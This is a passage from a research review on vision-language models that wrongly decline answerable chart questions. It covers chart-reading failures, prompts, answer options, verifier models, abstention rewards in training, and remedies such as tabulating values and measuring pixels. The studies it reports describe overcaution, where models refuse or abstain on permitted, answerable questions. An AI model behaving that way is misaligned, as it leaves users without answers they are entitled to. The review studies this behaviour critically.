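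Unwarranted abstentions can outnumber unsupported answers, even at a lower rate, if most questions are answerable. With 900 answerable questions and 100 that ask for something the chart lacks, GPT-5-mini would give about 84 unsupported answers and up to 181 unwarranted abstentions. It would make about 90 unwarranted abstentions if they were half of its failures on answerable questions, and about 18 if they were a tenth. Pixtral Large would make at most 19, based on its SciVQA scores.

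## How do failures of chart reading turn into claims of missing information?

Suppose a chart shows the number of bicycle shops in five cities in 2020 and 2025. Each city has a pale bar for 2020 and a dark bar for 2025, as shown in the legend. The axis is numbered in tens from 0 to 50, and the bars have no data labels. Lyon's pale bar ends at 20, and its dark bar ends halfway between 30 and 40. A user asks roughly how many more shops Lyon had in 2025 than in 2020.

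The answer is about 15. To reach it, a model has to find Lyon's two bars, match their shades to the years, read each bar against the axis, subtract one value from the other, and commit to the result. If it fails at any step, it may give a wrong answer or make a false claim about the chart.

| Step | Failure as a wrong answer | Failure as a claim of missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Find the bars | Gives the increase for the next city along | "The chart does not include Lyon." |
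| Match them to the legend | Swaps the years and reports a fall of 15 | "The chart does not say which bars are for 2020." |
| Read them against the axis | Reads the dark bar as 45 and answers 25 | "The bars have no values." |
| Combine the values | Adds them and answers 55 | "The chart does not show the change since 2020." |
| Commit to an answer | Works out 15 but replies with another number | "The increase cannot be determined." |

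Most tests require an answer, so there is much more evidence about wrong answers than about false claims that information is missing. Much of the evidence about these false claims comes from older models.

### Finding the right mark

Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, studied why models fail on reVLAT, the chart-reading test with randomized data. They asked four models each of its 53 questions five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and collected 1,060 replies. They also added the option "I'm not sure" and asked each model for a short rationale and the coordinates of up to five points it had focused on. Qwen3-VL answered 86% of the questions correctly, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 (75%), Gemini 2.5 (73%) and GPT-5 (49%). The researchers read the rationales for the 309 errors and sorted the errors into types.

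One type of error, "attention misalignment", occurs when a model understands the question but focuses on the wrong bar, segment or point. Duan and colleagues observed that this sometimes led to a "not sure" reply, but they do not count these cases separately. The 309 errors include both "not sure" replies and wrong answers, and the paper charts the types of error only for Claude. Because "not sure" replies counted as errors, the scores imply that Qwen3-VL gave them at most 14% of the time, and GPT-5 at most 51%.

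The coordinates are weak evidence of where a model went wrong. The model generates them as text after its answer, and they may not match the parts of the image that influenced the answer.

Models can be highly confident when they wrongly say that something is absent. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), which did not use charts, presents six examples that three open models all got wrong with more than 99% confidence. In some of them, the models said that a visible object was absent. Their answers hardly changed when the researchers removed the relevant part of the image, which suggests that the answers did not depend on that part. If the same happens with charts, a model that wrongly answers "the chart does not include Lyon" may not be expressing caution.

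A model may also refuse to answer because it cannot extract anything useful from an image. *CMMMU* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 150 wrong answers from GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision-language model, to Chinese college-level questions with images. The model had refused to answer in 12% of these cases, or about 18. The first reason the paper lists is that the model could not perceive the information in the image, found too little in the text, and waited for more. The other reasons concern sensitive matters such as religion, personal information and gender. The paper does not report how many refusals had each cause, and charts were only one of 39 kinds of image. The analysis is also early, so it gives little indication of how often current models refuse because they cannot read an image.

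### Matching the legend and reading the axis

Charts are harder for models when the values depend on a legend. Mukherjee and Ren (2025), in *EncQA*, tested nine models on 2,076 simple computer-generated charts that represent data in different ways. A model can read the length of a bar or the position of a dot against an axis, but it needs a legend to convert the area of a circle or the lightness of a colour into a number. These are the results for GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2-26B, with values counted as correct if they were within 5% of the truth:

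| What represents the value | GPT-4o: read a value | GPT-4o: find the largest or smallest | InternVL2: read a value | InternVL2: find the largest or smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 99% | 72% | 100% |
| Position | 54% | 93% | 48% | 83% |
| Area | 20% | 96% | 10% | 85% |
| Lightness of colour | 16% | 100% | 0% | 72% |

GPT-4o always found the darkest or lightest circle, but it rarely gave the right value for a shade. The study has no human scores, and some areas and shades may be too hard for anyone to read to within 5%. Those questions would be unanswerable at that tolerance under the working definition.

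The prompt asked for a single number, and nearly all the models gave one, so most failures to read a legend led to wrong numbers. The main exception was the chart specialist ChartGemma, which gave 279 replies without a usable answer. Mukherjee and Ren describe most of these as refusals to perform the task, which means ChartGemma refused between 6% and 12% of the 2,250 questions. It is not clear what reasons it gave.

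GPT-4V often abstained on charts with several colours when given the option. Bendeck and Stasko (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the GPT-4 Multimodal Language Model*, gave it the 53 VLAT questions three times and told it to reply "Omit" rather than guess. It omitted nine questions in all three runs. Every VLAT question has an answer, so this is a false-abstention rate of 17%.

GPT-4V omitted 8 of the 17 questions about pie, stacked bar and stacked area charts, which use several colours to represent data, but only 1 of the 36 questions about other charts. On ordinary stacked bar charts, it omitted four of the five questions and got the other wrong. Six of the nine omitted questions asked for a particular value. OpenAI had warned that the model might struggle with graphs in which colours or line styles vary, and with precise positions in an image.

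Early models also had trouble reading bars against an axis. *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?* (2025), the study that introduced reVLAT, began with a pilot that asked models to extract data from simple bar charts without data labels. The models made errors in all five attempts, with or without gridlines. When a chart had labels, the models relied on them, even on labels that did not match the bars. Masry and colleagues examined 150 replies to ChartQAPro and found that closed models' main problem was misreading values, often because the chart was crowded or the models had to judge the value from a height or an area.

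A model can score well on an older test despite this weakness. Mukherjee and Ren found that the text in the image was enough to answer 81% of the 1,250 human-written questions in ChartQA's test set. GPT-4o scored 85.7% on ChartQA but 38% on reading bar lengths in EncQA. A model that depends on printed numbers may find none on Lyon's bars and reply that the bars have no values. This is plausible, but tests that require a numeric answer cannot show how often it happens.

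Newer models are much better at reading charts. GPT-4V answered 28 of the 53 VLAT questions (53%) correctly in all three of its runs. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* reports a trial in which Claude-4.5 scored 80% and Gemini-3 scored 94%.

### Combining the values

A model can read every value it needs and still go wrong when it combines them. In an example from Duan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 had to count the Asian countries with slower internet than South Korea. It estimated South Korea's speed at 14.5 megabits per second and listed ten countries as slower, including China and Vietnam, even though it read both of their speeds as 16.8. Removing those two leaves eight, the correct answer, but Claude answered 11.

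EncQA reports a similar gap between reading a chart and combining what was read. GPT-4o counted shapes of a particular kind correctly 96% of the time, but it never gave the right average number of shapes per kind. This was partly because the prompt left no room for intermediate steps. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, got 56% of the averages right.

When this step fails and the model claims that information is missing, it is treating a value that is not printed as one that cannot be calculated. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in its reply to the question about recycled plastic.

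### Getting from the reading to the answer

*Seeing is not Enough* (2026) distinguishes perceptual failures from process failures. In a perceptual failure, the model does not extract the information it needs from the image. In a process failure, the model extracts that information, but its answer does not follow from it.

Lee and colleagues give an example that looks like a process failure. They tested models on charts that contradict well-known facts, and one question compares IBM's quarterly revenue with Facebook's. GPT-5.5 always gave the answer shown in the chart when neutral labels replaced the companies' names, and did so 97% of the time with the real names. With the real names and a prompt telling the model to trust the chart over its own knowledge, the figure fell to 29%. The model could clearly read the chart, so the failure came after that step.

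A conflict between a chart and a remembered fact might also lead to abstention, but the published results group "Omit" with the irrelevant answer options. Together they made up 12.7% of GPT-5.5's replies across all 48 questions in the main test.

In *Encoded but Not Routed*, Kumar, Ho and colleagues (2026) looked for process failures inside three open models. The models had to judge whether data supported or refuted 162 claims from scientific papers, with the data shown either as a table or as one of four kinds of chart. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right 81% of the time with tables and 69% with basic bar charts. InternVL3-8B was right 69% of the time with tables and 56% with basic bar charts.

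The researchers trained probes, the small classifiers described earlier, to predict the correct verdict from a model's internal activity. A model holds a list of numbers for each token of its input, including the pieces of the image, and updates these lists layer by layer. It generates its reply from the list at the final position. One probe used only that list, and another used the average of the lists at all positions. Each probe calculates the probability that a claim is supported as

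*p* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of numbers, *w* and *b* are values that the probe learns in training, and *σ* converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

Kumar and colleagues scored each probe by how often it gave a randomly chosen supported claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen refuted one. Guessing scores 50%. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B on basic bar charts, the probe that used all positions scored 88.9%, and the one that used only the final position scored 72.2%. With tables, the final-position probe scored 83.4%. They conclude that the models encode the information in a chart, but that too little of it reaches the position where they generate the answer.

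Kumar and colleagues also measured how strongly the final position draws on the image. A score of 100% would mean that the image's influence matches its share of the input. The two Qwen models scored 4–11% at the final layer, whereas InternVL3-8B scored 93%. They infer that the Qwen models largely bypass the chart, while InternVL draws on it but fails to integrate it into the answer. Asking the models to describe the chart first lowered accuracy on basic bar charts from 66% to 46% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but raised it from 56% to 60% for InternVL.

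A successful probe shows that a trained classifier can recover information from a model's internal activity, but not that the model uses that information when it answers. The probe also had an advantage over the model because it was trained on other claims labeled with their correct verdicts.

It is unclear why the probes that used all positions scored 84–89% with charts but only 65–70% with tables, although both contained the same data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that chart information is more widely spread across the input. Alternatively, some feature of the chart images may have happened to correlate with the verdicts. The researchers' probes trained on the claims alone scored 58–67%, so the claims were not enough to explain the chart scores. Ruling out a chance correlation with the images would also require a probe trained on the charts without the claims.

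Any link between these findings and abstention is an inference, because the models could answer only "Supported" or "Refuted". If little of a chart's information reaches the position where a model generates its reply, the model might respond much as if the chart lacked that information, or it might invent an answer. When Kumar and colleagues examined five of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's failures on charts, they mostly found invented values or names.

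*Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) reports a similar gap with documents, where models' replies do not always reflect information that a probe can recover. He and Chen describe another gap, between representing a question as unanswerable and abstaining.

### Misreading or too strict a standard?

A model might also read Lyon's bars correctly as 20 and 35 and still reply that the increase cannot be determined, because it treats only printed numbers as proof. A misreading could produce the same reply, word for word.

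In another of Bendeck and Stasko's experiments, GPT-4V's accuracy on 629 questions about bar and line charts rose from 31% to 87% when the prompt included the underlying data. This gain does not distinguish between the two explanations, because the data would help both a model that misreads bars and one that answers only from printed numbers.

GPT-4V's omissions on VLAT fit misreading better than a requirement for printed values. If it had required printed values, it should also have omitted questions about the values of ordinary bars. It omitted none of the four questions about the ordinary bar chart, and one of its two wrong answers gave an incorrect value for Japan's bar. This is not conclusive, because finding the value of a segment in a stacked bar usually takes a subtraction, and a model might give values it can read directly from an axis but not values it has to calculate.

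*Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?* removed the "Omit" option and told GPT-4V to guess, because the model tended to choose "Omit" when uncertain. GPT-4V then did better than chance on only 25 of the 53 reVLAT questions. This suggests that too strict a standard for answering was not its main problem. If it had been, forcing the model to answer should have revealed mostly correct readings. But the evidence is limited because the result covers all 53 questions, and the model would probably have omitted only some of them.

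Too strict a standard could explain more of the abstentions of newer models, since they misread charts less often. A tester could separate the explanations by taking questions on which a model abstains and changing one thing at a time:

| Change | If the model misreads the bars | If it accepts only printed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Require a best estimate | Estimates are often outside the tolerance | Estimates are usually within it |
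| Add a gridline at every unit and write the year under each bar | It abstains less | It abstains as often |
| Print the values on the bars | It abstains less | It abstains less |

A model could get close to the right answer by guessing a typical value. To check for this, the tester can redraw Lyon's bars at several heights and see whether the estimates change with them. An internal failure like the one Kumar and colleagues describe would probably look like misreading in this test, since the estimates would often be wrong even if a probe could recover the right values.

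Making the chart easier to read has the advantage of leaving the question and the instructions unchanged. Adding the years and the gridlines separately can also help the tester locate a reading failure. If the model starts to answer once the years are under the bars, it was probably having trouble with the legend, whereas if it answers only after the gridlines are added, the problem was more likely the axis.

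## How do prompts, answer options and training make models decline too readily?

A model that can read Lyon's bars as 20 and 35 may still reply that the increase cannot be determined. Its instructions may discourage estimates, the answer options may include "cannot be determined", or its training may have rewarded it for declining. Researchers have measured several of these effects, but mostly on text, photographs and diagrams, so they could be larger or smaller on charts.

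### Instructions

Some instructions restrict what counts as an answer. For one type of question in CharXiv, the prompt requires the answer to be a number explicitly written in the chart. The rule is reasonable there because the answers to those questions are printed. But the same rule would exclude 35 as the number of shops in Lyon, because 35 isn't written in the chart. A model that followed the rule would have to abstain or choose a printed number, such as 30 or 40 from the axis.

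A developer who copied this rule into a general chart assistant would impose the strict standard, under which only printed values count. A model trained on many such prompts might also apply the rule when nobody has stated it. Both effects are inferences, and CharXiv scores cannot confirm them because CharXiv includes the rule only with questions it suits.

Other instructions encourage abstention directly. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) told models to return the number 5 if their answer matched a list of five sample "uncertain answers", including "The answer is unknown" and "It is impossible to answer". The researchers designed this prompt for questions with no answer, such as what a mechanical horse eats, but also tested it on 1,000 answerable questions about photographs. LLaVA-7B, a small open model, abstained on 97.2% of the answerable questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash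 abstained on 15%, the lowest rate of the four models.

The prompt may have confused LLaVA-7B more than it made the model cautious. It required "the option number" but listed no options in this version, so the only number available was 5, which meant abstaining. LLaVA-7B abstained on 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, nearly the same rate as on the answerable ones. When the prompt did list four answers, it abstained on at most 4% of the unanswerable questions and mostly picked the first answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 60% of the unanswerable questions, 45 percentage points more than on the answerable ones, so it was at least distinguishing between the two.

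Both versions of the prompt contained the sample replies, so the results do not isolate the effect of those replies. In He and Chen's tests on photographs, models that received only the picture and the question almost never abstained on answerable questions. The 15% rate looks high next to that, but the comparison is rough because the questions and models were different.

Madhusudhan and colleagues tried a stricter instruction. Their test, MM-AQA, has 2,079 questions adapted from two existing tests, one on long documents and one on college-level problems with images. The college-level part has 553 science and engineering questions about images such as circuit diagrams and anatomical drawings. Of these, 300 are answerable, and the researchers made the other 253 unanswerable, for example by masking part of the image or rewriting the question to ask for something the image does not show.

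One instruction told the model to answer only if "super confident" and otherwise to reply "I Don't Know". It warned of "extreme negative impacts" from any wrong answer and said the user would be "imprisoned and fined" if the model made mistakes. With this instruction, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 41.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 1.2%.

With the warning, Sonnet 4.5 wrongly abstained on about 5% of the 300 answerable questions, as calculated from the published figures. It abstained on 21.6% of all 553 questions, or about 119. About 106 of those abstentions were justified (41.7% of the 253 unanswerable questions), which leaves about 14 unwarranted ones after rounding. Without the warning, the rate was close to zero. By the same calculation, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from about 1% without the warning to about 11% with it, and its accuracy on answerable questions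 fell from 68.3% to 61.8%.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's question) that described situations in which a model should not answer. With it, models abstained on more of the unanswerable text questions, without a significant loss of abstention precision, the share of abstentions that are justified. However, the false-abstention rate can still rise when precision stays constant. If a model goes from 100 abstentions to 200 and 90% are justified both times, its unwarranted abstentions double from 10 to 20.

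Some evidence suggests that wording matters less when a strong model reads charts. Researchers who varied the prompts for GPT-5 on chart questions found small and inconsistent effects on accuracy. But they could have missed an effect on abstention, because accuracy would not change if a prompt turned wrong answers into abstentions. The result also does not cover every kind of prompt, since GPT-5.5 did much better on VLAT when the prompt told it to extract the chart's values first.

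### Answer options

A printed option to decline can also increase unwarranted abstention. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the correct answers to two of every five questions about long texts. A printed "none" option raised the false-abstention rate of ten of their eleven models. The average for all eleven rose from about 6% to 17%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B had the largest rise, from 3.2% to 26.8%. The option also reduced the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 76% to 38%.

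The one exception, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, fell from 20.3% to 18.0%, which may have been chance. On a second set of texts, from school reading exams, its rate rose from 3.2% to 10.5%, and two other models were the exceptions.

With the "none" option, models abstained more often overall, but they also distinguished better between answerable and unanswerable questions. The average gap between abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions widened from 18 to 45 points. The trade-off depends on the mix of questions users ask. With 900 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones, the average changes would mean 38 fewer unsupported answers but 97 more unwarranted abstentions.

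The format without the printed option also differed in having models match five questions to one shared list of answers. Eltahir and colleagues tested a third format that asked each question separately but allowed "none" only through the instructions. Models answered an average of 57% of the unanswerable questions in that format, so printing the option accounts for about half of the fall from 76% to 38%. It may account for a similar share of the rise in false abstention, which the researchers report only for the first two formats.

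Results on charts suggest that a strong model can have an option to decline without overusing it. The early model GPT-4V often chose VLAT's "Omit" option, but Gemini 3.1 Pro must have almost never chosen it.

Ordinary answer options have the opposite effect, because they give the model something to choose. In one part of their study, Saadat and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 unanswerable questions about pictures of fictional characters. The model abstained on 14% of them when the prompt listed four wrong answers and on 79% when the prompt listed none. People usually ask about charts without listing possible answers, so a model that rarely abstains on a multiple-choice test such as VLAT may decline more often in conversation.

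### Examples in the prompt

Developers often put a few worked examples in a prompt to show a model what to do. An example that ends in a justified abstention may also make the model abstain when it should not. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, the study that produced 272 new abstentions on answerable questions, added three examples one at a time. The first two had answers in the report. The third asked about gallbladder stones, but the report described a stone in a nearby duct of a patient who no longer had a gallbladder.

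After the third example, the average false-abstention rate of the 13 models rose from 10.5% to 14.2%, and the share of unanswerable questions that they answered fell from 17.1% to 14.3%. Of the 272 answers that the models withdrew, roughly 207 had scored at least 0.5 out of 1 for matching the correct wording. The models gave a net 55 fewer unsupported answers, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout accounted for 34 of that reduction. False abstention rose in 12 models, but unsupported answers became less common in only seven.

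Some of this effect may have come from changing the prompt at all. Adding the first example led to 134 new abstentions on answerable questions, and adding the second led to 96, although both examples had answers. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of adding a third example from the effect of that example being unanswerable. Still, the third example led to 272 new abstentions, about twice as many as the first, so a general reaction to longer prompts probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

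The gallbladder example is a near miss, in which the report contains something close to the answer. Near misses help teach a model to check details, but they may also teach it the wrong rule. Suppose a chart assistant's prompt includes an example with a question about shops in 2019, a chart that starts in 2020, and "not enough information" as the correct reply. The example is meant to teach the model to abstain when the year is missing. If the chart's bars also have no data labels, the model could instead learn to abstain whenever the exact number is not printed. The radiology study did not test what its models had learned from the example, so this explanation is a guess.

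### A second model that checks the answer

Some systems have a second model check each answer before the user sees it. Madhusudhan and colleagues tested this on MM-AQA. One copy of a model, the reasoner, proposed an answer, and another copy, the verifier, received the question, the image and that answer. In the simplest version, the verifier could only approve the answer or replace it with "I Don't Know".

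The table shows the results for the 553 science and engineering questions. The false-abstention rates are calculated in the same way as before.

| System | Right on answerable questions | False-abstention rate (calculated) | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 60.7% | about 0% | 1.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with the stern warning | 59.7% | 5% | 41.7% |
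| Sonnet 4.5 with a verifier | 38.2% | 50% | 82.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with a verifier, up to three rounds | 39.3% | 49% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5 alone | 68.3% | 1% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 with the stern warning | 61.8% | 11% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5 with a verifier | 53.6% | 22% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5 with a verifier, up to three rounds | 59.1% | 12% | 45.8% |

With a verifier, Sonnet 4.5 abstained on about half of the 300 answerable questions. It abstained on 65.0% of all 553 questions, or about 359, including 210 of the 253 unanswerable ones (82.9%). On the part of MM-AQA made from long documents, the same setup had a false-abstention rate of about 42%.

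Many of the withheld answers were wrong. On the answerable questions, right answers fell from 182 to about 115, and wrong answers fell from 118 to about 36. If the reasoner gave the same answers with and without the verifier, the verifier rejected about 70% of its wrong answers and 37% of its right ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent.

The system lost about 68 right answers and avoided 82 wrong answers and 207 unsupported ones. Under the scoring rule described earlier, its score would therefore rise if the penalty for each mistake were more than about a quarter of a point. But nearly half of these questions were unanswerable. On the answerable questions alone, the penalty would have to be more than about 0.8 points for the score to rise.

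The verifier's instructions help explain the high false-abstention rate. They described its role as "adversarial" and stated that "incorrect approval is worse than abstaining". They also required it to abstain both when the evidence was insufficient and when the reasoner's answer was wrong. For example, if the reasoner misreads Lyon's bar as 45 and the verifier correctly reads it as 35, the verifier has to reply "I Don't Know" to a question it could have answered, because it may not supply its own answer.

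In the version with up to three rounds, the verifier could send an answer back with comments. This cut GPT-5's false-abstention rate from 22% to 12%, but GPT-5 also abstained on fewer of the unanswerable questions. The extra rounds made almost no difference to Sonnet 4.5's false-abstention rate, possibly because the verifier had to abstain if it still disagreed in the last round.

A fixed confidence threshold can have a similar effect without a second model. The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and counted low-rated answers as abstentions. The false-abstention rate was about 8% when they counted ratings of 3 or below, and about 34% when they also counted ratings of 4. A developer who sets such a threshold without testing it on answerable questions could discard a third of the answers to them.

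Another way of checking answers caused a smaller rise in false abstentions, but also a smaller drop in unsupported answers. The radiology researchers tried a rule that kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question. They chose the required number using half of the reports and tested the rule on the other half. With no examples in the prompt, the rule lowered the rate of unsupported answers by 4.0 points and raised the false-abstention rate by 1.0 point. Running 13 models for every question is expensive.

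### Rewards for "I don't know"

Prompts and checks act on an already trained model, whereas training can make abstention part of its usual behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earn more reward. If only right answers earn a reward, guessing is never worse than abstaining, the same problem that Kalai and colleagues identified in the grading of tests. One remedy is to give a smaller reward for "I don't know" than for a right answer.

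Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns *r*, which is between 0 and 1. As with the scoring rule, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above *r*. Ideally, training would teach it to recognise when its chance is that high.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can produce a model that always abstains. Early on, the model gets many problems wrong, while abstaining is easy and always earns some reward. Training therefore makes the model abstain more often overall before it has learned which problems it can solve. Once it abstains almost every time, it makes too few attempts to discover that answering would sometimes earn more.

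The mathematics makes this precise. Let *s*, *a* and *e* be the probabilities that the model answers correctly, abstains and answers wrongly on a given problem. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward,

*s* + *ra*.

Arora and colleagues prove that, as the abstention rate *a* approaches 1, the training update shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − *a*. At 99% abstention, the upper limit on the update is a tenth of what it is at 90%. Training therefore does very little to move a model that has drifted into constant abstention back towards answering.

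Rewarding a model for abstaining can train it to abstain every time. In one experiment, a small program in a maze could head for a difficult goal or an easy safe square. With a reward of 0.4 for the safe square, two standard training methods soon produced a program that always went there. With one of the methods, every reward tested from 0.3 upwards had this result, while a reward of 0.1 produced a program that almost never used the safe square. The language model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on mathematics problems with a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, likewise ended up abstaining on all of them.

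Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximizes

(1 − *r*) log *s* + *r* log(1 − *e*).

The first term rewards right answers, and the second rewards avoiding wrong ones. Because of the logarithms, raising *s* from 1% to 2% adds as much to the first term as raising it from 20% to 40%, so rare successes still matter. When trained this way with *r* = 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 21% of its training problems and abstained on 58%.

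Even this method, by design, produces many abstentions on answerable questions. The researchers trained the larger Qwen3-4B-Base with five instructions, each paired with a different value of *r*, and tested it on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. When told always to attempt an answer, the model got 79.1% of its answers wrong. With the most cautious instruction, only 8.9% of its replies were wrong answers, and the share of right answers was just 3.1 points lower.

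Every AIME problem has an answer, so the results imply a minimum false-abstention rate. The bold version answered 79.1% of the problems wrongly, so it can have solved at most 20.9%, and the cautious version can have solved at most 17.8%. The cautious version answered 8.9% wrongly, so it must have abstained on at least 100 − 17.8 − 8.9 = 73.3%. Most of those abstentions were sensible, because wrong answers fell by about 70 points while right answers fell by about 3. "I don't know" was also true, whereas a reply that the problems had no answer would have been false.

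However, a model gets the same reward for abstaining whether the question lacks information or the model lacks skill. A chart model trained with such a reward could learn to answer "the chart does not show this" in both cases, if the marking program accepted that phrase as an abstention. The AIME results do not show whether this happens, because the model in those tests had one standard phrase for declining.

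The habit of declining seems to carry over to other subjects. After the model had been trained on mathematics alone, Arora and colleagues tested it on AbstentionBench, which includes questions about history, medicine and geography. Its average abstention F1 rose from 0.472 with a fairly bold instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one. A program that always abstains scores 0.667 on any test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so the higher score is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. The model was also explicitly told to be careful, so training was not the only influence on its replies.

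### Training that has the opposite effect

Most reasoning training has rewarded right answers, and it appears to make models abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two text models with versions given further training in reasoning. The reasoning versions abstained on fewer unanswerable questions, with an average drop of 24%. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training usually covers. One of the reasoning models, s1, sometimes invented the missing facts and solved the resulting problem.

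One study tested Tülu 3, a family of open models with published versions from each training stage, to see how each stage affected abstention. Abstention on unanswerable questions generally improved as the models learned from example replies and then from comparisons between better and worse replies. It fell in the last stage, when the models earned rewards for answers that a program could check. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage.

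When s1 reasoned at greater length before answering, its accuracy rose, but it abstained on unanswerable questions only as often as before or less often. The reasoning often included doubts that did not appear in the final answer. The reasoning models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

The two sets of results are compatible because the rewards differed. Rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, while rewarding abstention encourages caution, sometimes far too much. So knowing that a model has had reinforcement learning is not enough to predict whether it will over-abstain.

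None of these reward experiments used charts. The closest evidence comes from the small model fine-tuned on optical spectra, which was trained on example answers instead of rewards and afterwards often abstained when any data were missing. Chart training could have the same effect if every example without data labels ended in "not enough information". The model could then learn to decline to read Lyon's bar.

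## What reduces unwarranted abstention without encouraging invented answers?

Forbidding a model to abstain would eliminate unwarranted abstention, but it would also turn every justified abstention into an unsupported answer. A useful remedy lowers the false-abstention rate without raising the share of unanswerable questions that the model answers. Testing a remedy therefore requires both answerable and unanswerable questions, but VLAT has only answerable ones, and ChartHal tested an instruction to abstain only on unanswerable ones.

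Researchers designed several of the methods below to reduce unsupported answers. The results still show how many unwarranted abstentions each method adds, and some of the methods might also be adapted to reduce those abstentions.

### Reading the values before answering

A model that has already written down a value for each bar is less likely to reply that the bars have no values. Das, Tarun and Mueller (2025), in *Charts-of-Thought*, tested a prompt that makes a model do this in four steps:

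1. List every number on the axes and put all the chart's data points in a table.
2. Sort the table from highest to lowest.
3. Compare each entry with the chart and correct any errors.
4. Answer from the corrected table alone, comparing the values one at a time.

One question was how many months coffee beans had been cheaper than in December 2014. The correct answer is 12. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.5 answered 5, and Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 9. With the four steps, GPT-4.5 answered 11 and the other two answered 12.

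On the 53 VLAT questions with altered data, the new prompt raised Claude's average score from 44.3 to 50.3, Gemini's from 42.7 to 46.7 and GPT-4.5's from 34.7 to 42.0. In pilot tests, accuracy fell by 18% without the instruction to make a table, and the checking step raised it by 14%. But Claude's score on bar charts stayed at 50% with the new prompt, and Gemini and GPT-4.5 did worse on treemaps, which show quantities as nested rectangles.

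Das and colleagues did not measure abstention. With the new prompt, Claude failed on 5% of the questions, down from 16%, so it wrongly abstained on at most 5%. But every question had an answer, so the results do not show whether the prompt also leads models to invent values that a chart lacks. An instruction to put all the data in a table could have that effect.

The table can also make estimates look more precise than they are. Suppose the bars for Lyon and Nantes are almost the same height, and the model enters them as 35 and 34. Under the fourth step, any value "even slightly below" the reference counts, so the model would conclude that Nantes has fewer shops, although the difference is within the reading error. A developer could ask the model for the lowest and highest plausible values for each bar, and for "not shown" wherever the chart has no data. This change would need testing on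 both kinds of question.

### Measuring the image

A model that can run code can measure a bar instead of judging its height by eye. Suppose that the 30 mark on the axis is 200 pixels from the top of the image, the 40 mark is 160 pixels from the top, and Lyon's bar ends at 180 pixels. The number of shops is then

30 + 10 × (200 − 180) / (200 − 160) = 35.

Each pixel represents a quarter of a shop, so misplacing the top of the bar by 2 pixels changes the answer by only half a shop. The measurement therefore gives a range as well as an estimate.

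Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) shows models working this way on scientific images. The company, which tests AI models independently, gave them each of 161 tasks three times, with tools for running code and inspecting images. A task counted as correct only if all three answers were correct. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 64%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second with 63%.

One task showed a gel, in which proteins form spots at heights that depend on their weight. The models had to find spot 22 and read its weight range from the vertical axis. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and correctly answered 40–50 kilodaltons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns to reach the same answer. It measured the marks on the scale and calculated a weight of about 48.7 kilodaltons for the center of the spot.

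xAI's Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and looked at 20 views of the image, but answered 50–70. It appears to have used the printed label "22" and its arrow instead of the faint spot itself. By Claude's measurements, the label is level with about 53 on the scale, just above the boundary at 50. Careful measurement could not correct Grok's answer because it was measuring the wrong thing. A model that matches Lyon to the wrong bar would have the same problem.

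More inspection did not reliably improve results across the whole test either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, but scored 60% to Sol's 59%. Repeating tasks exposed some unreliable answers. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi solved only 45% in all three attempts.

These are accuracy scores, and Artificial Analysis does not report abstentions separately. All the models compared had tools, so the comparison does not show how much the tools helped. Measurement seems most promising for a model that has found the right bar but declines because the bar has no label. The model can work out the bar's value from the axis, but if the axis has no numbers, any value based on measurement would be invented.

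### Turning an internal signal into a decision

He and Chen's results on photographs suggest that a model can represent a question as unanswerable and still answer it. VAD-R, the test they built to study this, has 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable. To remove questions whose wording revealed the label, they trained a probe on the questions alone and kept those that were hardest for it to classify. A second AI model then checked 4,066 candidate unanswerable questions against the pictures, and 926 passed. A person reviewed 100 of the final test questions and confirmed 93 of the labels.

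To find the internal signal, He and Chen averaged a model's activity separately over answerable and unanswerable questions, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question's position along this direction is its answerability score. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, the score ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one about 90% of the time, even when the prompt only asked the question. Yet the model abstained on only 13.3% of the unanswerable test questions.

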